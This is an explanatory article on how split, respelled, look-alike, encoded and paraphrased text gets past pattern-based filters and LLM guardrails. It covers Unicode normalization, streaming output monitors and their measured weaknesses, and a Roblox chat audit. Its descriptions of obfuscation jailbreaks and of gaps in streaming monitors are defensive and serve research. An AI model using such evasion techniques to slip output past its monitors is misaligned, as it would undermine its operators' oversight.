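# How Disguised and Split Text Gets Past Pattern-Based Content Filters, and Which Defences Hold

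## How content filters read text and why they miss disguised words

A content filter is a program that blocks, masks or flags text its operator does not want to let through. Operators run filters on game chat, forums, email and comment sections. They also use them to check what users send to an AI language model and what the model answers; a filter used in either position is called a guardrail. The oldest and cheapest design, the pattern-based filter, blocks text that contains a string from a list or fits a pattern written in advance. A newer design, the semantic classifier, is a trained model that judges text by its meaning.

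Pattern-based filters are fast, and a moderator can see exactly why one blocked a message. But people have long evaded them through obfuscation, which means changing how a word is written so that the filter misses it but the intended reader still understands it. For most of the history of filtering, that reader was another person. Now it may be a language model, since these models can also read misspelt, translated and encoded text.

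### Matching strings

The simplest filtering method is substring matching. A filter whose only listed word is "cat" compares those three letters with the first three characters of the message, then moves one character to the right and compares again, until it finds a match or reaches the end of the text. It blocks "my cat is asleep", but also "education" and "vacation", which contain the same three letters. IFTAS, an organisation that advises online moderators, warns anyone setting up a word filter about this kind of false alarm.

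The usual remedy is to require a word boundary on each side of the match, meaning a position where a letter or digit meets a space, a punctuation mark or the end of the text. This lets "education" through, but also "cats" and "bobcat", which the operator may have wanted to catch. On the chat platform Discord, moderators choose a matching strategy for each keyword. Discord's developer documentation, *Auto Moderation*, lists four: a keyword can match at the start of a word, at the end, anywhere in the text, or only as a whole word surrounded by white space. Moderators mark the choice with an asterisk. In Discord's example, `*cat` flags "bobcat" and "copycat". Without an asterisk, everything but capitalisation must match, including spaces, so "Test Filter" catches "test filter" but misses "testfilter".

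A regular expression is a compact way to describe a set of strings. `cats?` matches "cat" and "cats", `\bcat\b` matches "cat" between two word boundaries, and `c+a+t+` matches "cat" with any of its letters repeated. Discord describes a regular expression as a bunch of keywords packed into one, and recommends the method against people who misspell words on purpose. But whoever writes the expression still has to foresee the misspelling. Looser expressions also match more harmless text by accident. One that allows spaces and punctuation between the letters of "cat" will match both "c.a.t" and "vitamin C at breakfast".

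### Character codes and look-alikes

A computer stores each character as a number, called its code point, and nearly all current software takes these numbers from Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems. The word "cat" is stored as 99, 97, 116 and "CAT" as 67, 65, 84, so a program treats them as different strings. Most filters therefore begin with case folding, which makes texts that differ only in capitals identical for comparison. The W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a working draft from the main standards body for the web, points out that the default folding does not suit every language, because Turkish has both a dotted and a dotless i. It also notes that folding destroys information, since nobody can tell afterwards whether a German "ss" was once an "ß".

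Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different codes. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most fonts, but its code is 1072, while the Latin letter's is 97. If a writer replaces the "a" in "cat" with the Cyrillic letter, a reader won't notice the change, but a substring search for 99, 97, 116 won't find the word. *Confusable Character Detection in Erlang*, from the chat and dating company Grindr, gives the example of "Bob" written in three unusual characters. People can usually tell what it spells, but a computer comparing the bytes finds no resemblance to the ordinary spelling.

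The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* explains that characters sharing a shape have separate codes because Unicode encodes characters, not their drawn shapes. Latin "B" and the Greek capital beta look the same in most fonts, but their lowercase forms are "b" and "β", so software that treated them as one character could not convert Greek text to lowercase. The duplication is permanent, and the number of characters keeps growing. An early edition of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* counted a little over 96,000 characters. Version 18.0, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) released in September, has 172,808.

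Some characters are invisible, and several of these are necessary in ordinary writing. In Persian, an invisible character that stops two letters from joining distinguishes the word for "names" from the word for "a letter", so a program that strips it everywhere will make the two words identical. Variation selectors, which are also invisible, normally specify which form of the preceding character to display. In version 18.0, the Consortium added recommendations for making their improper uses visible, because research had shown that invisible sequences of them can be used to attack AI applications.

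### Where the filter and the reader differ

All of these failures happen because the filter and the final reader process the same text differently. The filter works on character codes, while the reader, whether a person or a language model, works out the words from the codes and the meaning from the words. Forbidden text gets through when the reader can understand it but the filter's rules allow it. The same mismatch also causes false matches, as when a filter for "cat" flags "education" because it contains those three letters.

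The size of the gap depends on the reader as much as on the filter. Base64, a standard way of rewriting data in 64 plain characters, turns "cat" into "Y2F0". Few children in a game chat could read that, so the operator of a chat filter loses little by ignoring it. Many language models can decode it, so the same filter in front of such a model would let through disguised text that the model understands.

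Each common disguise breaks a particular assumption of the filter:

- Splitting puts spaces or punctuation between the letters of a word, or spreads the word over several messages. The filter's assumption is that a listed word arrives in one unbroken run, inside a single chunk, the piece of text that it checks as a unit.
- Respelling, as in "kat" or "c4t", breaks the assumption that the writer will use the spelling on the list.
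- Look-alike characters break the assumption that text which looks the same has the same codes. Invisible characters break a related one, that the stored string contains nothing beyond what appears on the screen.
- An encoding is a reversible rewriting in another set of symbols, Base64 among them. Here the filter depends on receiving text in directly readable form.
- Translation defeats a list that assumes its own language. An English list has no entry for "gato".
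- Paraphrase and code words, which language models can produce in quantity, do away with the listed word altogether. "A small pet that purrs" breaks the assumption that a meaning needs particular words. If two parties have agreed that "umbrella" means a cat, the meaning is not even in the message, and a filter that checks messages one at a time assumes that it is.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) includes several of these in a larger catalogue of jailbreaks, which are prompts that manipulate a language model into unsafe output. It sorts them into seven families, one of which is encoding and obfuscation. Its explanation of why this family works applies to the model's own safety training as well as to any filter in front of it. Developers train a model to refuse on a certain range of text, and a disguised request lies far outside that range, but the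 model may still understand it. Researchers call this gap between what the safety training covers and what the model can read mismatched generalization.

### Canonicalize, then match

Defenders can catch disguised words by converting text to one standard form before checking it, a process called canonicalization. The program unifies equivalent characters, maps look-alikes to a common letter, repairs spacing, and decodes any encoded text it recognises, then checks the result against the filter's list. It can do this on a copy, leaving the original message unchanged. Two public sets of rules from the Unicode Consortium cover part of this process.

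The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), which programmers know as UAX 15, distinguishes two kinds of equivalence between characters. Canonical equivalence holds between different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as one code or as "e" followed by a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and covers variants that may look different, such as the wide letters of East Asian typography, superscripts, circled numbers and the joined "fi" of printed books.

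Normalization first breaks every character into its parts, using either the canonical rules alone or the compatibility rules as well. It then sorts accents and other marks into a fixed order, and either leaves the parts separate or recombines them. These choices yield four forms. NFD (separate) and NFC (recombined) use only the canonical rules, while NFKD (separate) and NFKC (recombined) also use the compatibility rules. NFKC is usually the useful form for a filter. It turns "cat" written in wide letters into the plain word, whereas NFC leaves the wide letters unchanged.

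All four normalization forms leave ASCII text (unaccented English letters, digits and basic punctuation) unchanged, so "c4t" and "c.a.t" stay as they are. The forms also keep accents, so "cát" still doesn't match "cat", and they don't merge letters across alphabets, so the Cyrillic "а" remains Cyrillic. The Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because they erase distinctions that can carry meaning, as when a superscript becomes an ordinary digit. Two strings that are each in normal form may not be in normal form once joined, because an accent at the start of the second can attach to the last letter of the first. A program that normalizes chunks separately therefore has to normalize again where the chunks join.

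Look-alikes across alphabets are the subject of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), or UTS 39. Its main tool is a table that assigns each confusable character a prototype, the character or characters that stand for its shape. From that table a program computes what the standard calls a skeleton. Leaving aside the extra steps for right-to-left scripts, it

1. puts the string into NFD,
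2. removes characters that are invisible by default,
3. replaces every remaining character with its prototype,
4. applies NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. For example, "cat" with a Cyrillic "а" and "cat" in Latin letters both have the skeleton "cat". The filter must compute skeletons for both its list and the message, because a skeleton is only a key for comparison. The Unicode Consortium likens it to a hash code and advises against displaying it. Skeletons can change between Unicode versions, so an operator who stores them must recompute them after an update.

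Converting Grindr's "Bob" to ordinary letters takes both tools. NFKC converts the "o" and "b", which are letters from mathematical notation. It doesn't convert the "B", which comes from an ancient alphabet called Old Italic, so only the look-alike table can match it to an ordinary "B".

NFKC and the confusables.txt table can also conflict. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo reports that the table has about 6,565 entries and that it and NFKC convert 31 characters differently. NFKC goes by what a character is and the table by its shape, so the result for those characters depends on which the program applies first.

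The Unicode Consortium wrote UTS 39 for identifiers, such as user names and web addresses, where the danger is that a person mistakes one name for another. Its limits matter more when a content filter uses it. In version 17 the Consortium stated that collecting data on "gatekeeper-confusable" strings, which are meant to get past an automatic check, was not a current goal. A newer text of the standard omits that sentence, but the procedure is the same and goes by shape alone. It changes the digit 1 to a lowercase "l", which it resembles, but the table has no entry for 1 typed in place of "i", a substitution that relies on the reader's guesswork.

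Comparing skeletons also causes false alarms. The Russian word for litter, "сор", has the same skeleton as the English "cop", and the Consortium says its tests for confusable strings are likely to flag many legitimate strings in Latin or Cyrillic. A filter could instead flag any word that mixes alphabets, which catches the disguised "cat" without a table of shapes. But this check misses words written entirely in another alphabet's look-alikes, as "scope" can be in Cyrillic, and in running text it has to allow legitimate mixtures such as the Russian "XML-документы" ("XML documents").

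### Classify by meaning, and check more of the context

Canonicalization cannot turn "a small pet that purrs" into "cat", so a defender needs a semantic classifier to catch paraphrase and translation. Developers train one on many texts that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. It returns a score, and the system blocks text that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. Giarrusso and colleagues list the OpenAI Content Moderation API, Perspective API and Llama Guard as examples of such external safety modules, which are typically trained classifiers or language models further trained on safety data.

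A classifier relies on training examples instead of a list, but a disguised word can fall outside the range of those examples, just as a misspelling can fall outside a list. The classifier may also take its text as tokens, the pieces, often parts of words, that a language model's tokenizer cuts text into, and a change of spelling changes those pieces. Guardrails run on every message, so operators have reason to keep them small and cheap to run, and a small classifier may fail to read text that the large model behind it reads easily. Canonicalizing the text first helps because it makes disguised text more like the classifier's training examples. It is also worth checking the original text, since the disguise can be evidence of intent and canonicalization removes it.

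Both methods still check only the text they receive. If a word arrives as "c", "a" and "t" in three messages, neither a list nor a classifier can find it in any one of them. The third family of defence gives the filter more context. The filter can store the last few messages and check them joined together, check a whole conversation, or check a model's answer along with the question. This uses more memory and adds delay, and a longer text is more likely to contain an accidental match.

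Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, an Italian and English language model, in two-hour sessions. They collected 1,364 adversarial conversations, with an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts in each. The students were told to attack over several turns, so the average doesn't show how often people would do so without instructions. It is consistent with the researchers' broader criticism that developers test existing defences on single prompts, while real attackers can spread their intent over several turns that each look harmless.

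### Measuring a filter

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 messages through a filter, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 | 45 |
| Let through | 20 | 855 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches: 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked messages that really were harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter wrongly blocks, here 45 of 900, or 5%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

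F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a filter cannot earn a good F1 by blocking everything.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. If the aim is to get past the filter and 20 of the 100 harmful messages do, the rate is 20%. When there is a language model behind the filter, testers often count only attempts that also draw a harmful answer. If the model refuses 8 of the 20 messages that reach it, the rate falls to 12%. Published rates are therefore comparable only if they count the same thing.

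Precision depends heavily on how rare harmful messages are. In a chat with one million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, the same filter would catch 800 and wrongly block 49,950. Its precision would drop from 64% to under 2%, even though its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. Recall can also mislead, because it averages over whichever harmful messages the tester included. If 60 of the 100 harmful messages were in plain spelling and the filter caught all of them, it caught only 20 of the 40 disguised ones. Its recall on the disguised messages, which matter here, would be 50%, compared with 80% overall.

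### Fixed tests and opponents who adapt

A fixed test set contains only the disguises its makers thought of. If a filter and a test are built from the same table of look-alike characters, the filter will score very well, but that score doesn't measure how well it catches words with spaces between the letters. The developers may also have adjusted the filter until it passed the test.

Even with a fair sample, a test measures a filter's average catch rate over many texts, while an opponent needs only one text that gets through and can keep trying. If a filter catches 95% of disguised messages and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 64% for 20 attempts and 92% for 50.

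Real attempts are not independent. Twenty variants of a trick that the filter handles well may all fail, so the formula can be too pessimistic. But feedback makes evasion more likely than the formula implies, because a player who sees a message masked learns which spelling to avoid. Once a spelling works, the player can reuse it and tell friends. The filter's recall for that word is then close to zero in practice, even though its test score is still 95%.

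Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat a defence and change their approach as they learn, comes closer to this situation. Its results depend on the conditions of the test. Withstanding weeks of attempts by people who can see a filter's scores is much harder than withstanding an afternoon of blind guessing, so a red-teaming result should be reported with the number of attempts, the time allowed and the feedback the testers received.

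## Filtering a language model's answer as it streams

Chat programs usually stream a language model's answer, showing the user each token as the model produces it. NVIDIA's developer guide *Stream Smarter and Safer* explains that they do this because it makes the wait for the first word much shorter, although the model writes no faster.

A filter that waits for the finished answer is too late, because by then the user has read it. So the filter has to check the text in chunks, and a chunk can end anywhere. Suppose the filter's list contains "black cat" and the answer arrives as "I saw a black" followed by " cat on the wall". Neither chunk contains the phrase. If the filter joins the two before searching, it finds the phrase, but the first chunk is already on the user's screen, so the filter can only hold back the second. The split here is accidental, but people exploit the same gap on purpose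 when they split a word over several chat lines.

### Overlap windows

The common remedy is to include the end of each chunk in the next check. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for placing checks around language models, works this way. By default, it collects 200 new tokens, puts the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk in front of them, and checks all 250 together, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200, the second covers 151 to 400, and the third covers 351 to 600. The user still receives each token only once.

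An overlap of *k* tokens keeps any phrase of up to *k* + 1 tokens whole. When the phrase's last token arrives in a new chunk, at most *k* of the phrase's tokens lie before that chunk, and the overlap includes them all. A phrase of *k* + 2 tokens can get past the filter if only its last token falls in the new chunk, because the other *k* + 1 tokens don't fit in the overlap.

With the default settings, any passage of up to 51 tokens, or roughly two English sentences, is guaranteed to reach the filter whole. A 100-token passage is split only if it ends within the first 49 tokens of a new chunk, so about three quarters of such passages also arrive whole if they end at random positions. Disguising text weakens the guarantee because the limit is measured in tokens, not letters. A tokenizer that stores "cat" as one token will usually need several for "c.a.t", so a long phrase with dots between its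 letters can be too long for the overlap even when the plain spelling would fit.

A filter that matches strings needs only the whole phrase, but a semantic classifier may need more context, since the meaning of a sentence can depend on a topic named 300 tokens earlier. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and warns that chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but risk missing violations that span chunks. The overlap also adds proportionally more processing when chunks are small. At the default settings, the filter processes 25% more text than the model writes. In NVIDIA's low-latency example, with 50 new tokens and 20 carried over, it processes 40% more and guarantees only that phrases of up to 21 tokens stay whole.

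### Checking before or after release

An operator must also decide whether to send each chunk to the user before or after checking it. In NeMo Guardrails, the `stream_first` setting controls this. It is on by default, so the user receives new tokens before the check runs. If the check fails, the stream stops with an error message, but the user already has the text. NVIDIA leaves it to the application to handle this. The application can erase the text from the screen, but that does little good if the user has read it or another program has saved it.

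With the setting off, the user never sees a blocked chunk, but the text appears later. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes four seconds to fill a 200-token chunk, and the user sees nothing until the toolkit has checked the first chunk. Each later chunk also waits for its own check.

What a filter's recall means depends on whether the filter checks each chunk before or after releasing it. If it checks afterwards, it could catch every harmful answer in a test and still show the user up to 200 harmful tokens each time. If it checks first, it can hold back the chunk that completes a phrase, but the user has already received any part of the phrase that was in an earlier chunk. Holding back the rest is usually enough for a listed phrase, but the first half of a long set of instructions may be useful without the second.

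### Withholding the chunk that completes a match

In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (August 2026) asked whether a pattern-based filter can check each chunk of a streamed answer without searching the whole answer again, yet make exactly the same decision as a filter that searches it all each time.

Frost's filter works from an ordered list of rules, which the paper calls families. Each family is a pair of regular expressions, and it matches when both have matched somewhere in the answer so far. If two families become complete in the same chunk, the one higher on the list supplies the label for the block. The reference procedure, which defines the correct decision, does the following for each new chunk:

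1. If it has already blocked the answer, it keeps the block.
2. Otherwise it adds the new chunk to all the text so far.
3. It searches the whole text for each family, in order.
4. If a family matches, it withholds the chunk. If none does, it releases the chunk.

The faster filter saves its progress between chunks instead of repeating the search. It runs each regular expression as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that record how far a match has progressed. The pattern `cat` has four states: nothing yet, "c", "ca" and "cat". If a chunk ends in "the ca", the state "ca" stays active, and a "t" at the start of the next chunk completes the match. Several states can be active at once because a new match may begin at any character. Between chunks, the filter stores the active states for each pattern, the last character it read, and a flag for any match that later text cannot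 undo.

Frost's filter needs the flag because a word may continue into the next chunk. The pattern `\bcat\b` should match "cat" only as a whole word, but if a chunk ends with "cat", the next may begin with an "s". The filter treats the end of the chunk as a temporary end of the text and counts the match as provisional. It cancels the match if an "s" follows, and marks it as stable if a space or punctuation mark does.

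Frost demonstrates this with a harmless family that needs both `\bcolor\b` and `\bshape\b`. The model's answer arrives in four chunks.

| Chunk | Text so far | "color" | "shape" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | "color" | provisional match | no match | release |
| "s " | "colors " | no match | no match | release |
| "color " | "colors color " | stable match | no match | release |
| "shape" | "colors color shape" | stable match | provisional match | withhold |

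After the first chunk, "color" looks like a whole word. The second chunk turns it into "colors", so the match disappears, and a filter that had permanently recorded it would now be wrong. In the third chunk, "color" appears again, followed by a space, so the match is stable. The fourth chunk completes the family with "shape", and the filter withholds that chunk.

This last decision is based on a provisional match. If the model was about to write "shapes", the full sentence would not have broken the rule, and the filter would have released it if "shapes" had arrived in one chunk. Whether a harmless sentence gets through can therefore depend on where a chunk ends. The reference procedure has the same flaw because it also checks only the text received so far. An operator could avoid the false alarm by holding back an unfinished last word until the next character arrives, which would add a short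 delay.

### The equivalence theorem

Write *c*₁, *c*₂, … for the chunks and *x*ⱼ for the text after chunk *j*. Let F(*x*) be the first family on the list whose two patterns both match in *x*, or "none". The reference decision B starts at B₀ = none. After chunk *j*,

Bⱼ = Bⱼ₋₁ if that is already a block, and Bⱼ = F(*x*ⱼ) otherwise.

The theorem states that the filter with stored state makes the decision Bⱼ after each chunk, up to and including the first block. This holds for every list of families in Frost's pattern language, every finite text and every way of dividing the text into chunks.

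The proof uses induction twice. The first induction goes character by character and shows that, for a single pattern, the stored state always gives the same result as a fresh search. This is clear for an empty text. Suppose it holds for a text *x*, and the next character is *q*. Any partial match that can continue with *q* either began earlier, so its state is already active, or begins at *q*, which the filter allows for by adding the pattern's start state at every character. The filter can also settle any word boundary left open at the end of *x*, because *q* is now known. The new active states are therefore exactly the ones a fresh search would reach. To decide at the end of a chunk, the filter settles the open boundaries on a copy of the state, as if the text ended there, so the original state stays correct for whatever comes next.

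The second induction is over chunks. Both procedures start with no block. If they agree after a given chunk and have blocked the answer, both keep the block. If they agree and have not blocked it, the first induction shows that every pattern gives the same result in both after the next chunk, so they find the same complete families and choose the same one from the list. Since the program gets the decision before it sends the chunk, both withhold the same chunk.

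No overlap of fixed size can achieve this for every pattern. The expression `cat.*dog` matches "cat" followed by "dog" on the same line, with any number of characters between them. If the two words arrive in different chunks, with more characters between them than the overlap can hold, the overlap no longer contains "cat" when "dog" arrives. The automaton needs only one state to record that "cat" has occurred on the current line, however long the line is. An overlap still makes sense for a classifier that keeps no record of earlier chunks.

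### Tests and limits of the exact filter

Frost wrote the filter in Python and TypeScript. To check that the code follows the method in the proof, Frost compared both versions with the reference procedure at every chunk boundary. The test texts included exact matches, near misses with one letter changed, line breaks and characters from outside the English alphabet. The test divided each of 10,000 generated texts into random chunks in ten ways, and split hand-picked matching texts at every possible character. Frost found no mismatches in 101,653 cases using the company's own rules or in 100,345 cases using a public substitute for them.

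The speed test used a harmless text of 16,384 characters. It compared the stored-state filter with Python's built-in regular expression engine, which searched the whole text again after each chunk. These are the median times over 25 runs:

| Characters per chunk | Stored state | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 32 | 31.4 ms | 192.7 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 128 | 29.6 ms | 48.4 ms |
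| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

The stored-state filter reads each character once, so its running time hardly depends on chunk size. Repeated search rereads the text from the beginning with each new chunk. With 64-character chunks, it makes 256 passes and reads about 2.1 million characters in all. With 512-character chunks, it makes only 32 passes and finishes sooner than the stored-state filter, because the built-in engine is much faster per character. An operator who releases text in large chunks therefore gains no speed from the stored-state filter. Frost timed only the Python version, on one machine.

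The filter applies its own rules exactly, but it does not normalize text, and it treats all non-ASCII characters as the same symbol. A rule that blocks "cat" therefore misses the word when it is written with a Cyrillic "а" or in full-width letters. Frost acknowledges that adding normalization would require a new proof. This is difficult because normalized chunks may need normalizing again where they join, and the user may already have received the first chunk.

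The theorem also does not address the meaning of the text. Frost describes the company's four families as a small backstop and does not estimate how much harmful text they catch or how much harmless text they block. The families are secret, so outsiders can test the method only on the public substitute. Readers can check the proof, but the evidence that the production code works comes from HEOSSI, the Singapore company whose product Bee contains the filter. Frost is its founder and chief technology officer, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the results when the paper appeared.

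### Monitors that judge each token

Catching a paraphrase as an answer streams requires a classifier that can judge unfinished text, and classifiers trained on complete answers do this badly. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter classifier on complete answers. It wrongly flagged 37% of harmless answers when run on them as they streamed, compared with 7% when run on the full text.

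Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, scores each new token for harmfulness based on the user's prompt and the answer so far. Training it required labels for individual tokens, so they built FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompts and answers. A language model first marked the harmful sentences. A program then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful, leaving out function words such as prepositions. The monitor was also trained to classify whole answers, with a penalty that pushed its token and answer classifications to agree, since a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token.

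The monitor stops an answer once it has counted *k* harmful tokens. In the researchers' tests, raising *k* increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The researchers suggest a low *k* for services used by children and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people more. With *k* tuned on separate data, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers was above 0.95, and the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average.

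Those results come from FineHarm itself, so the monitor was trained and tested on labels made by the same rough method. *PGuard* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba, later tested the largest version on eight sets of answers. Its F1 was again high on FineHarm, at 0.973, but averaged 0.782 across all eight. Its lowest score was 0.590 on XSTest, which contains many harmless texts with alarming words. Labelling every noun and verb in a harmful sentence as harmful may well teach a monitor to react to such words.

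Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, also judges every token, but the team labelled its data more carefully. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) looked for the exact token at which an answer becomes unsafe. They cut each harmful answer off after every token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. This test alone would place the boundary too early, because models sometimes continue a harmless beginning in a harmful way. So another model judged only the text up to the candidate. The first token that both tests flagged became the boundary, and every token from there on received the answer's unsafe or controversial label.

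The monitor flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, so a single stray token doesn't block it. Because it judges partial answers, its F1 score is about two points lower, on a scale of 100, than that of the Qwen3Guard version that reads complete text. People also marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the monitor's first flag fell in that sentence in about 86% of them. It did less well on the reasoning text that some models write before their final answer, detecting unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of 569 cases.

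Like Frost's automaton, Qwen3Guard-Stream keeps its state and processes each token only once. The version for complete text can also monitor a stream, but it must reprocess the whole answer so far after each chunk, so its running time grows much faster as answers get longer.

### Waiting for the end of the sentence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, argue that checking an answer token by token leads to false alarms and needless checks, because a fragment of a sentence carries too little meaning for a stable judgment. Their monitor, SentGuard, waits for the end of each sentence and then judges the answer up to that point. The user sees a sentence only after it has passed.

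SentGuard reduces the delay by checking one sentence while the language model writes the next into a hidden buffer. The average answer in the researchers' simulation had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model had paused for every check, the user would have waited an extra 576 milliseconds. Running the two in parallel cut the extra wait to 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because the model took longer to write a piece than SentGuard took to check one. At 320 tokens a second, the extra wait rose to about 100 milliseconds. The user also has to wait for the first sentence to be complete, and an answer without recognisable sentence endings would stay in the buffer until the model had finished.

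The researchers trained SentGuard on 62,000 complete and partial conversations, choosing many of the partial ones from around the sentence where an answer turns unsafe. Averaged over five test sets, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point.

### Tokens or sentences?

SentGuard's results support only part of the case against judging an answer token by token. On the four of five test sets that its researchers did not create, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.7% of unsafe answers within two sentences, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But their false positive rates were almost the same, at 8.1% and 8.5%, and Qwen3Guard-Stream had the lower rate on two of the four sets. The Alibaba researchers' tests also count against the idea that judging tokens in itself causes false alarms. On answers to harmless requests,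 the Streaming Content Monitor wrongly blocked 5.3% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 1.0%. Both judge every token, so the fivefold difference must have another cause.

Even SentGuard's lead in early detection may come more from its training than from judging whole sentences. When Yu and colleagues trained it on complete answers alone, it flagged 61% of unsafe answers within two sentences on WildGuardTest, one of the four outside sets. Adding partial answers to the training raised this to 89%, though both versions judged whole sentences. None of these papers reports a fair test of sentence-level against token-level monitoring, which would train both kinds of monitor on the same examples.

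Early flags are also not always correct. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, asked people to mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers. Both the Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to flag an answer before that point. The researchers say this happens because training with token labels teaches the monitors to react to single keywords. Such a flag counts as a success when monitors are scored on detection within the first two sentences, even if the harmful part only begins in the fifth.

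Fang and colleagues' own monitor also scores every token rather than waiting for whole sentences, but it takes its signals from inside a classifier trained on complete answers and needs no token labels. In their tests it beat the other streaming monitors. In the Alibaba researchers' tests it did poorly, with an average F1 of 0.634 on answers, and it wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless answers in XSTest. The Alibaba researchers had to calibrate it themselves because no official settings were available, so the comparison may be unfair. Still, the finding that token-trained monitors react too soon is better supported than the proposed fix.

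Flagging an answer before its harmful part is a fault only if the monitor is supposed to judge what the model has already written. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained their monitor, StreamGuard, to forecast what comes next. They too had language models continue unfinished answers, but they used the average harmfulness of the continuations directly as the training target, without Zhao and colleagues' second check that the text was already unsafe. On the 813 answers from the Qwen team, the larger version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, against 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. It missed 4.9% entirely, against 7.9%.

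All 813 answers in this test were unsafe, and any flag before the end of the marked sentence counted as on time, so the test could not penalise a forecast for coming too early. The marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the answers, so the test contains few that turn harmful late. On the harmless answers in XSTest, the two monitors had nearly equal false positive rates, 4.5% and 4.6%. Forecasting caused no extra false alarms there, but an operator who uses it accepts that the monitor will sometimes stop an answer that contains nothing harmful so far.

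PGuard, the newest design, separates how often a monitor reports from how much text it takes into account. It can update its memory at every token but report a score only at every tenth. It uses the internal signals of the model writing the answer rather than a language model of its own, and it slowed the output of a 122-billion-parameter model by about 1% to 2%. Its developers labelled segments of text, on the grounds that harm usually shows in phrases or passages rather than single tokens. On the same model, a version with memory reached an F1 of 0.860 on answers, compared with 0.795 for a version that judged each position without it. This supports Yu and colleagues' view that evidence of harm builds up over a stretch of text, but it also shows that a monitor can gather that evidence before a sentence ends.

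The comparisons do not report results for disguised and plain text separately, so it is unknown how well any of these monitors handles disguised answers. Zhao and colleagues list obfuscation and paraphrase among the ways people may get past Qwen3Guard. A monitor that reacts to keywords may miss respelled keywords. Frost's filter also misses them, so running the two together, as Frost suggests, would not help unless the operator also canonicalizes the text.

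## Messages split across lines in Roblox chat

In a game chat, unlike a streamed answer, the sender chooses where each chunk ends by pressing Enter. The most detailed public evidence of people exploiting this comes from Roblox, a platform of user-made games with about 144 million daily visitors, many of them children. Roblox filters chat messages before other players see them and replaces text it detects as unsafe with hash signs.

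*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026), published in May, is an outside audit of that filter covering 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The researchers wanted to know which kinds of unsafe message stay visible and what people do after the filter masks something they wrote.

### Recording and transcribing the chat

Roblox has no interface for collecting chat, so the researchers recorded it on video. They joined public servers of four popular games (Brookhaven RP, Adopt Me!, Royale High and Berry Avenue RP), with the age setting at both 9 and up and 13 and up. They recorded 336 hours at various times in 2024 and 2025, using a script that reconnected to the servers every hour. The video shows the chat as players saw it, after filtering.

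The researchers used optical character recognition, which reads letters in images, to turn the video into text. Roblox's chat window is transparent, and the moving scenery behind it interferes with recognition. They therefore made six versions of each frame, varying the processing and inverting the colours, and accepted a reading only if the software's average confidence was above 95%. Otherwise, they suppressed the background and tried again, and if that failed, they read the text line by line with a lower threshold. The software recovered 91.8% of the 10,731 messages they had transcribed by hand, and its text was on average 97.4% similar to the transcriptions.

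The researchers may have deleted some of the disguised retries that their audit was meant to find. A message stays on screen for many frames, so to avoid counting it repeatedly, they removed texts that were more than 85% similar to another. But "my cat is asleep" and "my c@t is asleep" share 15 of their 16 characters, which makes them about 94% similar.

### Screening two million messages

The researchers divided the text into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines, which they call conversations, and had a language model pick out the ones worth reading. To choose the model, two people labelled 2,000 blocks by hand. Excluding 33 that were not in English left 287 unsafe blocks and 1,680 safe ones. The researchers tried four open models on their own computers, so that no messages went to an outside company. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did best, with an F1 of 44%. Its precision was 32%, so about two-thirds of the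 blocks it flagged were safe. It also missed more than a quarter of the unsafe blocks, with recall given as 71.4% in the paper's results table and 72.4% in its discussion.

The screening in the main study probably missed a larger share of unsafe blocks than it did in the test. The test counted three of the model's four labels as unsafe, including "possibly safe", but the main study kept only the 5,208 blocks labelled "absolutely unsafe", and a stricter cut-off can only lower recall. The researchers also took the worked examples in the model's instructions from the labelled blocks used in the test, which may have inflated the model's score.

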